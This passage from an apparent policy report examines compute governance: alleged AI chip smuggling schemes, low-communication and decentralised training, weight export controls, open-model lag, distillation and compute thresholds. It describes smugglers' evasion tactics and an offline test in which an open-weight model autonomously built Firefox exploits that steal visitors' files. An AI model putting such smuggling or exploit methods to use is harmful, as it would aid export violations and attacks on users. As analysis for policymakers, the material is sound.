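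The failed verification is the most likely reason the deal ended, though prosecutors do not say so. The servers were just as small and useful as the ones that got through elsewhere, but in this case two companies checked the buyer before shipping.

The Supermicro case shows a more determined effort to evade the checks. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that the defendants had a Southeast Asian company order the servers, repacked them in unmarked boxes, sent them to China, and then filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas for auditors to inspect. EconoTimes reports that Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number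 stickers onto the replicas.

The technology does help the smuggler here, because a metal box with the right sticker looks much like a server that is switched off. But an inspector could have detected the fakes by plugging in a few machines, or by verifying the chips' identity and location over a network. The August audit also came too late to prevent the diversion that prosecutors date to April and May, so a better inspection would have exposed the scheme sooner but would not have recovered those servers.

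The prosecutions are also slow. Prosecutors charged the Georgia defendants 29 months after they placed their order, and Lui's alleged shipments date from 2023 and 2024. Buyers may have finished training several models by the time anyone is arrested. The penalties can be light compared with the profits. Conspiring to violate export law carries up to twenty years in prison, but *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for such a conspiracy. One of the Georgia defendants drafted a message promising "millions of dollars in profits per order".

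Law enforcement stops some shipments before they arrive. In the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), prosecutors allege four export attempts through a sham real estate company in Florida. Two succeeded and agents stopped the other two. The 400 A100s that got through have only about as much computing power as 126 H100s, and the chips that agents stopped were newer and more powerful.

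### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose missing chips make up a large part of the documented total, is the hardest case to blame on the technology alone, because most of the warning signs were in company records. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) draws on New York Times reporting to trace the company's early history. In November 2023, three weeks after the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese-owned companies, a new company in Singapore took over ownership of Megaspeed from a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, who later became Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

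Megaspeed then signed up Alibaba as its main customer, borrowed billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars of chips. Sellers shipped the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was formally a Singaporean company. If its real owners were Chinese, the 2023 rule already covered those sales, and enforcing it only required establishing who the owners were.

The US government noticed fairly early but moved slowly. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, but by its own account it did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist seventeen months later, on 23 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*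 (2026). The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police had found no offence but were still investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had learned of the government's investigation in 2024. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look at some of the chips in its data centres. Huang argued that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, which makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that it treated Megaspeed like any other customer.

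Huang's argument about the supply chain is partly right. McGuire reports that Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers after June 2025, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Because the chips are interchangeable, a company that Nvidia refuses can buy from one that Nvidia supplies, so this part of the problem does come from the technology. But Aivres needed no licence only because of the gap for Chinese companies inside the United States, which Congress or BIS could close.

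In November 2026, fifteen former officials and policy experts, including McGuire, asked the Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia had "deliberately blinded itself to export control violations". A person familiar with the matter told reporters that Nvidia is not the target of any national security investigation. Nvidia's board has set up a committee to look into export compliance. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing, chairman Tim Scott asked whether the country could entrust its most sensitive technology to such companies "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A seller that has to find reasons to refuse a profitable customer has a conflict of interest even if its staff are honest, and BIS had too few people to do the checking itself.

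### Smuggled centrifuges

Specialised equipment leaks too. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s. His network later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003, officials stopped a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. A factory in Malaysia had made the parts and shipped them through Dubai. Its owners said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

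Parts made to a centrifuge's exact dimensions have very few other uses. Even so, Khan's suppliers used much the same methods as the alleged chip smugglers: a front company, a busy port in a third country and a harmless description of the goods. The network also operated for many years before governments broke it up. Smuggling by itself is therefore poor evidence that general-purpose hardware is the problem. In both trades, the cargo was valuable and easy to move, and governments mostly took the paperwork on trust.

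Because AI chips are general-purpose, a dealer can sell them to any company or university that wants to use AI, in lots of eight or eight thousand, while Khan had only a few governments to sell to. More buyers make room for more smugglers, so catching one matters less. A smuggled server also needs only power and a network connection to work, whereas Libya had to assemble the parts it bought and find uranium and engineers, and it gave up its programme before it had a working enrichment plant.

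China wants ASML's extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines at least as badly as it wants Nvidia's chips, but nobody is known to have smuggled a complete one into the country. Each machine is the size of a bus, ASML knows every buyer, and its engineers have to keep the machine running. This suggests that a product's size, the number sold and the buyer's dependence on the seller decide how easily it leaks. A chip that could only train AI models would be as easy to smuggle as an H100, though smugglers would have fewer innocent buyers to hide among.

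On this evidence, weak rules and limited enforcement explain most of the leakage up to 2026. Stricter enforcement would still miss some leakage because of the technology, but how much is unknown. The November 2026 rule is the best test so far because it requires licences for the countries that appear in the prosecutions but doesn't change the chips. If the trade in expensive servers from Malaysia to China shrinks in 2027 and doesn't reappear elsewhere, enforcement was the main problem. If similar volumes start arriving through Vietnam or India, where C4ADS has already found shipments, the case for blaming the technology will be much stronger.

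## Training one model across many sites

Smuggling and small rentals tend to leave a developer with chips scattered across many sites. Whether scattered chips can train a large model depends on how much data they have to exchange. Until recently they had to exchange so much that a leading model needed one very large, tightly connected cluster, and many proposals for physical control still rest on that assumption. Satellite tracking works because the buildings that house such clusters are big, and BIS's limit on rentals works best if a customer can't combine many small rentals.

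### Why training has favoured one site

Developers usually train a large model by giving each of several groups of chips a copy of it and a different portion of the training data. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. The groups exchange and average their gradients, make the same change to every copy, and go on to the next step. If the exchange is slow, the chips stand idle until it finishes.

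Connections get much slower with distance. Chips in one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same building exchange tens of gigabytes a second (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). An internet connection typically carries a few hundred megabits a second, roughly a thousand times less than the link between servers. Because the chips work in step, one broken chip can also hold up all the others. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A data centre has spare machines and staff to deal with failures, but volunteers on the internet can leave at any moment.

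Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through an example. Suppose that people with home connections, which upload about 60 megabits a second, tried to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, and exchanged full gradients at every step:

- **Number of steps:** 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per step ≈ 235,000
- **Time per exchange:** 2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 megabits per second ≈ 8 days
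- **Total:** 235,000 × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

The 2 is there because each participant must send a gradient and receive one. The total covers only communication and does not account for the fact that no home computer could hold a model this size.

### How developers cut the traffic

The most important change was to exchange less often. In 2023, researchers at Google published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each node, which can be anything from one server to a whole data centre, trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The nodes then compare how far their copies have moved and update the shared model:

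new shared weights = old shared weights − step size × average of (old shared weights − each node's weights)

With a step size of one, this simply averages the copies. DiLoCo also carries over part of the previous updates (momentum), which makes the model much better, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). All nodes then resume training from the new shared weights. DiLoCo's developers found that nodes could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic 500-fold.

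The copies drift apart between exchanges, and this gets worse with more nodes. Epoch AI reads the published experiments as showing that going from one node to eight costs as much quality as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a single site:

1.5^(log 10,000 ÷ log 8) ≈ 6

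The sixfold penalty for 10,000 nodes is only a rough estimate, because it is extrapolated from just eight nodes. It still suggests that the penalty falls mostly on networks of many small participants. A company with eight data centres would lose a third of its compute, while a network of 10,000 volunteers might lose five sixths.

Developers also send less in each exchange. They can round the numbers, as Prime Intellect did when it trained INTELLECT-1 using 8 bits per number instead of 32 in its exchanges. They can also send only the largest changes and save the rest for later rounds. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods in *Covenant-72B*. They divided the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, or about 146 times. Their nodes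 also took 30 steps between exchanges, so each node sent about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent the full update after every step. The same saving would cut Epoch AI's 5,000 years to a little over one.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, also lets the chips keep computing while they communicate. It divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times, so the connection never has to carry the whole model at once. A node sends a fragment, continues training, and applies the combined result a few steps later. Together with sending the data as 4-bit numbers, this reduces the bandwidth that training needs by a factor of about 100, according to Epoch AI.

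All these methods require each node to hold the whole model. Pluralis Research, a company that wants to train models on consumer hardware, splits the model's layers between nodes, so a home computer needs to hold only a few of them. The nodes then have to send each other intermediate results at every step, but Pluralis has found a way to compress these about a hundredfold. Larger models suit this approach better, because widening a model increases the computation faster than the amount of data the nodes exchange.

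Reinforcement learning needs the least communication between sites. Much of the work is having the model attempt tasks, which a node can do alone once it has a copy of the weights. The node sends back only the attempts, which are text. Nodes can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so they don't have to wait for the newest one.

### Large companies with several data centres

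A company that owns its data centres can avoid most of these compromises by laying better cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run that would use 10 gigawatts, about ten times the power of the largest AI site operating in November 2026. The run would span 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The plants' operators might not be willing to supply that much power, so the choice of sites is only an illustration.

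In this design, the sites exchange full gradients at every step, without using any of the DiLoCo methods. A 100-day run would have about 4.8 seconds for each of its 1.8 million steps. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Sending the gradients of a 72-trillion-parameter model takes about 0.2 seconds if neighbouring sites have a connection of 6 petabits a second, which is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and the exchanges would lengthen the run by at most five days.

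Companies already do this on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres 1,000 km apart. Kryś and colleagues add that OpenAI used several data centres for GPT-4.5, though the distance between them isn't publicly known.

Microsoft has the most advanced publicly known project of this kind. It has linked its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, and plans to add others. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the aim is for sites in different states to train new models together. TechInformed reports that the company added 120,000 miles of fibre for its network in a year. That is a large commitment, but Microsoft's announcement of the network's purpose doesn't show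 how well a leading model trains on it.

Power is the main reason to spread training across sites. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to connect clusters in different regions. Utilities are often reluctant to promise several gigawatts to one customer at one site, and large grid connections can take more than four years. But a single campus is simpler to run, has fewer links that can fail, and needs permits from fewer authorities. It would also be better suited to a new training method that needed more communication. Epoch AI therefore expected companies to build the largest sites they could and link them only when they had to. In practice, Microsoft is linking its sites while still enlarging the one in Wisconsin.

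Google has also shown that training one model across many sites may not need special cables. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing links between data centres can provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation on the same connections. Google's Gemma 4 models averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks when trained with the new method, against 64.4% with ordinary training. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for the ordinary method.

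If that ratio held for Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, the 6 petabits a second would shrink to about 25 terabits, an eighth of what MAREA carries. Nobody has tried this on a model anywhere near 72 trillion parameters, which is 6,000 times the size of Google's test model. Still, the result weakens Heim and Pilz's argument that the owner of a secret network would have to lay a lot of conspicuous cable, though it doesn't affect their argument about chip purchases.

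### Models trained over the internet

Decentralised projects do without both the special cables and the single owner. Developers can estimate the size of their runs from the rule that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token. For Covenant-72B, the largest so far, this gives:

6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

The table applies the same rule to the models that Lidin and colleagues compared. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%.

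| Model | Where it was trained | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | One cluster | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7% |
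| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

INTELLECT-1 mainly showed that the method worked. At its peak, it used 112 H100s in 14 places, and the nodes spent about 18% of their time waiting for one another. Epoch AI estimates that it was about as capable as a specialised coding model from the same period with 1.5 billion parameters and a similar amount of training compute. Nous Research's Consilience was larger but did no better than guessing on MMLU. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company says it has verified that such training is possible and will now turn "from provability to performance".

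Prime Intellect tested decentralised reinforcement learning with INTELLECT-2, which it trained from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 nodes generated attempts at tasks. They used about four times as much compute as the nodes that updated the weights, so most of the work needed little communication. INTELLECT-2 seems to have done worse on later benchmarks than QwQ-32B, though Kryś and colleagues caution that the cause may have been a weakness in reinforcement learning generally and not the decentralised set-up. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional cluster.

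Covenant-72B, announced by Covenant AI in March 2026, is the first such model to compare well with conventional models of its size. It beat both large models in the table on MMLU but scored below both on four of the other six tests. After further training for conversation, it solved 64% of a set of school maths problems and K2 solved 79%, but it did better than K2 on harder competition problems. However, the models it is compared with are old, and Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem "a bit old fashioned" in 2026.

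At least 70 participants contributed over the run, but only about 17 in an average round. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, which would cost around $330,000 at the price Epoch AI assumes for similar chips. So the project pooled small professional clusters, and home computers could not have joined. The nodes trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds on the exchange, so they were training about 94% of the time.

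The Covenant-72B paper reports that training needed a download speed of no more than 500 megabits a second per node, which looks too low. Even after compression, one node's update is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 16 of them at that speed would take around eight minutes. The participants probably had faster connections than this, which would make Covenant-72B weaker evidence about what people can do with an ordinary internet connection.

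Pluralis-8B, from July 2026, is better evidence on that point. Avraham and colleagues trained it over 40 days on 330 nodes, most of them consumer GPUs, whose owners could join and leave as they liked. It has 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. Training took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a little over a twentieth of Covenant-72B's total. The network processed 63% as many tokens as data-centre H100s with the same nominal computing power would have. The model's error stayed close to that of a reference run in one cluster.

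A single donor can still fairly easily provide more training compute than these networks. In September 2026, the non-profit Open Athena began training an open model on chips given by the foundation of Jensen Huang and his wife. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token and will be trained on 18 trillion tokens. This training will take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

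### Can decentralised training catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest decentralised runs about 1,000 times below the largest models of the day, such as xAI's Grok 4. But they were growing much faster. Since 2020 their compute had risen about 20 times a year, while compute at the frontier was rising 5 times a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

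years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5)

Closing a 1,000-fold gap in training compute would take five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which fits a gap of about 2,000-fold. That is roughly the gap between Consilience and Grok 4, which used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The decentralised trend did not hold in 2026. Staying on it would have required a completed run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of the year. Covenant-72B used a twelfth of that compute, less than twice as much as Consilience, and later decentralised runs were smaller. If the frontier has kept growing at 5 times a year, it is now at about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the gap has widened to a factor of around 5,000. The gap would never close at the rate of the past year, and even at the old growth rates it would take a little over six years to close, until early 2033.

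This update is uncertain because companies rarely publish how much compute they use, and its figure for the frontier simply extends the earlier trend. If the frontier had not moved since Grok 4, the gap would still be about 1,000. One year is also a short time, and a single well-funded run could restore the trend.

The networks may also be slower than Epoch AI thought. It estimated that Covenant AI's network ran at 9 × 10^17 operations a second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. At that speed, Covenant-72B would have taken about six days to train. But the batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues give imply about 80 days and a speed nearer 7 × 10^16, more than 4,000 times slower than the data centre.

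Epoch AI was optimistic about the technology and doubted mainly that decentralised projects could gather enough chips. It used two earlier projects as a guide to how large they might get:

- **Folding@home**, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. Over 100 days that would make a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4.
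- **Bitcoin** has attracted about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

The Folding@home figure is probably too high for AI training, since simulating proteins needs less communication, and Kryś and colleagues warn against applying its speed directly to AI. Bitcoin's machines are useless for AI, but the Bitcoin figure shows how much hardware people will buy when a network pays them, as Covenant AI's network also does. A decentralised training run at the frontier would therefore need investment on the scale of Bitcoin's, from investors who prefer it to an ordinary data centre that does the same work with fewer chips. If the estimate of a sixfold loss at 10,000 nodes is right, decentralised training would match the frontier in quality more than a year after matching it in compute.

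Epoch AI concluded that decentralised developers were unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, and evidence from 2026 makes that conclusion look more likely to hold. It matters less for laws with a fixed compute threshold, because the largest training run possible with Folding@home's peak computing power would use twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though only a small fraction of the compute in a frontier run.

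### Finding the sites

When a large company spreads a training run over several data centres, each one is still easy to see. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images and company statements that Fairwater Atlanta has 636 megawatts of computing equipment and the equivalent of 769,000 H100s. Satellite tracking becomes unreliable below 100 megawatts, and all 23 sites in the 10-gigawatt design would be well above that. But an observer can no longer infer the largest possible run from the largest site, and a government would have to ask the owner which sites are working together, because images do not show this.

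Decentralised training may leave no site worth looking for, since a server with eight chips fits in any office building. So far, though, these runs have been very easy to notice because they depend on recruiting strangers. Pluralis had a public dashboard, and Covenant AI's participants registered on a public blockchain, where anyone, including an official, could count them or join. A developer who wanted secrecy would have to give up open recruitment and find the hardware some other way.

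Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a developer who already has enough chips could still avoid registration and monitoring rules by spreading them across sites. Rahman recommends countermeasures that include chip tracking and whistleblowing.

### Counting the chips

Spreading a training run across sites increases the number of chips it needs, so counting chips is more robust than looking for buildings. The count has to be by owner rather than by site, as it would be in a chip registry, and it has to include small lots. A few hundred smuggled chips used to be of little use for training a large model unless they joined many others at one site. Low-communication training makes such lots more useful. So does the ability to mix chips, since Google found that two generations of its chips could work together in one run without hurting the model.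 Poor connections likewise can't be relied on to stop a customer from combining small rentals, so BIS would have to know who the customer is.

Consumer GPUs are the largest gap in any count of chips, because the Chip Security Act would exclude them and export rules mostly do. The gap is small for now. At the output per node that Pluralis achieved, a training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 2.5 million contributors for 100 days. The volunteer computing project Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, when the pandemic made the public unusually enthusiastic.

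### Stopping a run

A company that trains a model across several sites can stop training at all of them, and a government with authority over the company can order it to. A government that controls only one of the sites has less control over the run than it used to. Under conventional methods, losing one site interrupts the whole run. Google designed Decoupled DiLoCo so that the remaining groups of chips keep training and the missing one can rejoin later. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates a run on 2.4 million chips with frequent breakdowns. Training ran 42% of the time with all the chips in one group and 99% of the time with 16 groups. Google wanted to protect runs against broken hardware, but the same design would also protect them if a local authority cut the power to one site.

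The groups still depend on a central program that combines their updates, and it needs updates from a minimum number of groups. Anyone who controlled that program could stop the groups from building a shared model, although each could go on training its own copy.

The decentralised runs of 2026 also depended on central services. In Covenant-72B, a validator tested each contribution and chose which to include, and the participants exchanged their updates through storage run by the American company Cloudflare. Templar's *Checkpoint One* adds that one validator kept the saved versions of the model that newcomers needed in order to join. Pluralis had a single service that admitted new nodes. Its network recorded 607 departures in 40 days, so closing that service would probably have emptied the network within weeks. A court with authority over the operator could have shut down any of these services,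 though the participants might have set up replacements.

Covenant AI's network kept running after its founders left, which suggests that organisers are at least partly replaceable. The founders, the team behind Covenant-72B, left in April 2026, and others took over and announced a run to train a trillion-parameter model, as BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes. By August, the network had produced Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a 10-billion-parameter model that came out of an open competition and was much smaller than Covenant-72B.

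Stopping a run also does not erase the partly trained model. Pluralis split its model so that no contributor ever had all the weights, although the company saved copies on its own servers. Each of Covenant-72B's participants held the entire model, and Covenant AI published intermediate versions. If a government had shut that run down halfway, dozens of people would still have had the half-trained model and could have continued training it.

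## Copied models and cheaper training

Like a factory, a finished model is a form of capital that costs a lot to make and then does useful work for as long as somebody runs it. But a model is much easier to copy, because anyone who has its weights can duplicate them and run the copy on any suitable chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) from January 2026. One H100 chip running at peak speed would take about 186 years to do that much computation. Downloading a trillion-parameter model takes less than five hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

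Copying a model also leaves less evidence than smuggling a server to China, because the original model stays where it was, whereas an auditor can find that a server is missing from its rack. But people need chips to run the copied weights, so a government that has lost control of the file may still be able to limit how much they do with it.

### The export control on weights

The US government briefly tried to control model weights directly. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added model weights to the control list as entry 4E091. The entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, except those whose weights the developer had published.

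BIS dropped its plans to enforce the rule four months later, amid protests from industry and US allies, according to Morrison Foerster. The entry stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS deleted it along with most of the rule.

Even if enforced, the entry would have covered very little. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is below the limit. The licence requirement would not have stopped theft, and developers could publish a model without a licence. The entry mainly let BIS decide whether a company could deliberately send secret weights abroad, so deleting it made no difference to models that were already public.

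Other US policy has mostly left open models alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The framework doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

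### What a downloaded model needs

A trillion-parameter model just fits in the memory of one server with eight B300 chips. Renting such a server cost less than $60 an hour in late November. One server is far below BIS's limit on rentals to Chinese companies and too small to identify by satellite. Smaller models need even less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier models within a year. Export rules mostly don't restrict those cards.

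One experiment gives an idea of what somebody could do with so little hardware. Software developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker who studies the fix can work out the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's researchers gave this task to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In an offline test, the model attacked six recent versions of the Firefox browser. It worked without human input, at a cost of about $1,000 per version, and built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker.

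A thousand dollars rents one B300 for less than six days. It's hard to imagine a chip control that would deny a criminal that much computing without also denying it to every small business. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome, and Mozilla could reduce the danger by delivering its fixes faster, but both limits depend on software defences rather than control over chips.

Aarne and Petrie accept this weakness in their plan for built-in chip controls. They expect that malicious actors could still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but think governments could control the most powerful models anyway, and that those carry the greatest risks to international security. This is reasonable if the danger comes mainly from the newest models, but less so if a model from last spring can already break into a browser.

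### How far behind open models are

The gap between open and closed models determines how long a new ability stays with the companies that developed it. Raschka (2026) measured this gap in days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He looked up each open-weight release's score on the Progress Index, a scale the testing company Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. He then found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

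| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the best open model. It scored 337, while the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

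Other measures of general ability give similar results. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems optimistic, since Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024 and Raschka's figures show no steady narrowing since. Mozilla has also long advocated open software.

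The lag is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM 5.3 with earlier closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM 5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models AISI had tested before. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also concluded that GLM-5.2 was "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

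These numbers could be too low for two reasons. Companies often have stronger models that they haven't released, and Raschka could count only public ones. Open models may also do better on tests whose questions developers can see. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Open models could therefore lag by three months on an index but by longer in unfamiliar work.

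### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model (the teacher) many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains a weaker model (the student) to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 compares two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series. DeepSeek trained one version with reinforcement learning, and it scored 47% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. DeepSeek trained the other on about 800,000 examples it had prepared, mostly with R1, and that version scored 73%. For a model of that size, copying a stronger model worked much better than reinforcement learning.

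It was probably also cheap. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student went through them twice, the training took:

6 × 32 billion parameters × 8 billion tokens ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

One H100 running at peak speed could do that in about 18 days. The total is less than 1/6,000 of the EU's threshold, though it excludes the compute used to train R1 and the original Qwen model.

Distillation gets around physical control almost completely, because the student's developer needs only text from the teacher. A company that sells access to a closed model can check its customers, look for suspicious patterns of questions, and close accounts. But 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost only $100,000 at $25 per million tokens, which is not an unusual bill for a business customer. These safeguards don't apply to an open-weight teacher, because the developer can run it without an account.

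Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the open models' progress comes from distillation. The reported effect of American safeguards on Z.AI's GLM-5.5 suggests that at least one developer depends on distillation. It can explain why developers who use it stay close behind the leaders without overtaking them, since a better model must exist before they can train on its outputs.

### Why compute thresholds lose their meaning

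The EU treats a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing a "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise, and the developer has to test the model, protect it and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

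Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) put a number on Ball's point that developers get more out of each operation. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls roughly threefold a year. For an ability that once took 10^25 FLOP, that gives:

10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 4 × 10^23 FLOP after three years

That is slightly less than the volunteers behind Covenant-72B used. The estimated halving time is uncertain, ranging from 5 to 14 months, so after three years the same ability would take between about 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24. The threshold becomes outdated in either case.

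The computing power that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI (2026). Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of training a model to a given ability by a factor of about 4.5 a year. At that rate, matching the result of a $100 million training run would cost about $1.1 million three years later.

Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models regularly outperform older, larger ones, and better data can replace some training. Counting training compute also leaves out improvements made after training, as Ball argued too. She therefore expected fixed thresholds to fail and recommended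 adjusting them over time and combining compute with other measures of risk.

Epoch AI's data mostly support her. The last column gives the score on its capabilities index, where GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is at 158:

| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
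| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
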